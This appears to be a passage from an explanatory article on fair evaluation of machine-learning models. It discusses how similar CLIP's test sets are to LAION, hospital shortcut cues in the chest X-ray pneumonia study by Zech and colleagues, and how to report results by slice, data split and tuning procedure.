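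The correction leaves the LAION models' accuracy on sketches unchanged, but shows that it is about what one would expect from their accuracy on both ImageNet and web images. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's advantage came mainly from its training data. However, the broader data improved performance on web images and sketches together, rather than making the model unusually good at handling distribution shift. Someone who needs to classify sketches can simply compare the models' accuracy on sketches.

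Shi and colleagues note several limits. Their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. It also assumes that the two reference collections are more like each other than like the outside data. They had to label the YFCC and LAION tests automatically, by matching captions to category names, so those labels contain errors. They also question whether the outside tests are still absent from the training data of models trained on much of the web.

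### How unfamiliar is the outside test?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined that last question in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used a CLIP model's embeddings to find each test image's closest match in two training sets, ImageNet and a version of LAION with about 400 million images. For a test set of sketches, the closest LAION image typically had a similarity of about 0.8 and the closest ImageNet image about 0.65, where 1 means identical.

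LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. For the standard ImageNet test images, the figures were 0.14% for LAION and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set. So the usual labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" suit a model trained on ImageNet, but they partly switch for a model trained on LAION. For three of the other common tests, the two training sets were about equally similar to the test images.

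Similarity also predicted accuracy. CLIP recognised 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION and 35% of those with nothing similar. This doesn't prove that similar training images caused the success, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and better represented on the web. The researchers therefore retrained the model after removing up to 150 million of about 200 million images, in order of similarity to the sketches. Accuracy on the sketches fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first than when they removed images at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images did no harm.

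In their main experiment, which was more selective, they measured the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was closer. This left each test image at least as far from LAION as from ImageNet. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost some accuracy on some tests but still performed well overall, so near-copies of test images can't explain most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models.

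The same group later found that CLIP models trained only on natural photographs do much worse on drawings and paintings. Both results can hold, because removing the closest match to each test sketch can leave many other drawings in the training data. Together, they suggest that CLIP needs to train on drawings, though not on drawings that closely resemble those in the test. A check for near-duplicates would detect a memorized test, but it would not show whether a whole style was new to the model.

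### New patients, new hospitals and later years

Medical researchers often divide one collection into training and test sets, usually at random, so that both sets contain the same hospitals, scanners and years. This requires care when patients have several scans each, because dividing the scans at random can put the same patient in both sets. A split by site keeps whole hospitals out of training, and a split by date trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones.

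Zech and colleagues showed how much the choice of test set can matter in a 2018 study of pneumonia detection. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the probability that it ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network scored 0.931. On X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data, it scored 0.815, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

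The higher score depended heavily on the network recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. The score is based on pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test, which is more than the network scored in Indiana.

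Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data to control how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When it was ten times as common at one system, the network's score rose on the pooled test but not in Indiana.

A random split of pooled data can therefore overstate the performance of a wide model that uses the hospital as a clue. Testing each hospital's patients separately removes the benefit of that clue and measures the gap between the wide model and the specialist at each hospital, which a single score for the pooled patients can't do. Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data shows how well the model would work for a new customer.

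When the test data was collected can matter as much as where. A hospital may replace its scanners or change how it records a diagnosis, and a random split puts examples from before and after the change in both the training and test sets. A hospital that plans to use a model next year learns more from a test on its most recent patients than from a random split. For models trained on the web, using test examples created after the training data was collected also helps keep the test out of that data. A wide model is more likely to have seen the test in training because it has trained on more sources.

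A site split is not always the better choice. If a hospital will use a model only on its own patients and can retrain it regularly, a low score at another hospital may be irrelevant. If a park never moves its wildlife cameras, a test on new photographs from those cameras matters more than a test on other cameras, such as the one Ramanujan and colleagues used.

### What a fair comparison must report

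Results are most useful when every model's score is published separately for each slice. A hospital with 70% knee scans can then calculate which model would do better on its own patients, which it can't do from an average that has already fixed each slice's share. The scores also need margins of error, preferably from several training runs, because a small difference in scores can shift the break-even share a lot.

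The slices need a precise description. "Integration problems" is too vague without the problem generator, as is "chest X-rays" without the hospitals and dates. The report should also state how the researchers divided the data, how similar the test examples are to each model's training examples, and which clues, such as the source of an image, could give away the answer. A comparison about robustness also needs a reference test for each model's training data.

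A reader needs to know how many slice examples each model trained on, how many examples it trained on in total, how often each one repeated, and how large the model was, because any of these can change the gap. Chen and colleagues add that papers measure computation in tokens, training steps, arithmetic operations or hours, and that converting between these depends on details such as the length of the texts and the hardware setup. They recommend stating which parts of a method a developer could reuse and which would have to run again for a new model or dataset. This matters when a wide model needs one large training run and each specialist needs a small one.

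Researchers should choose the mixture, the length of training and the best version of each model using data kept separate from the final test, and report which data they used. They should also give both models the same opportunity for tuning. If they stop training the specialist at its best score on knees and the wide model at its best average over all anatomies, part of the gap on knees will come from the different stopping rules.
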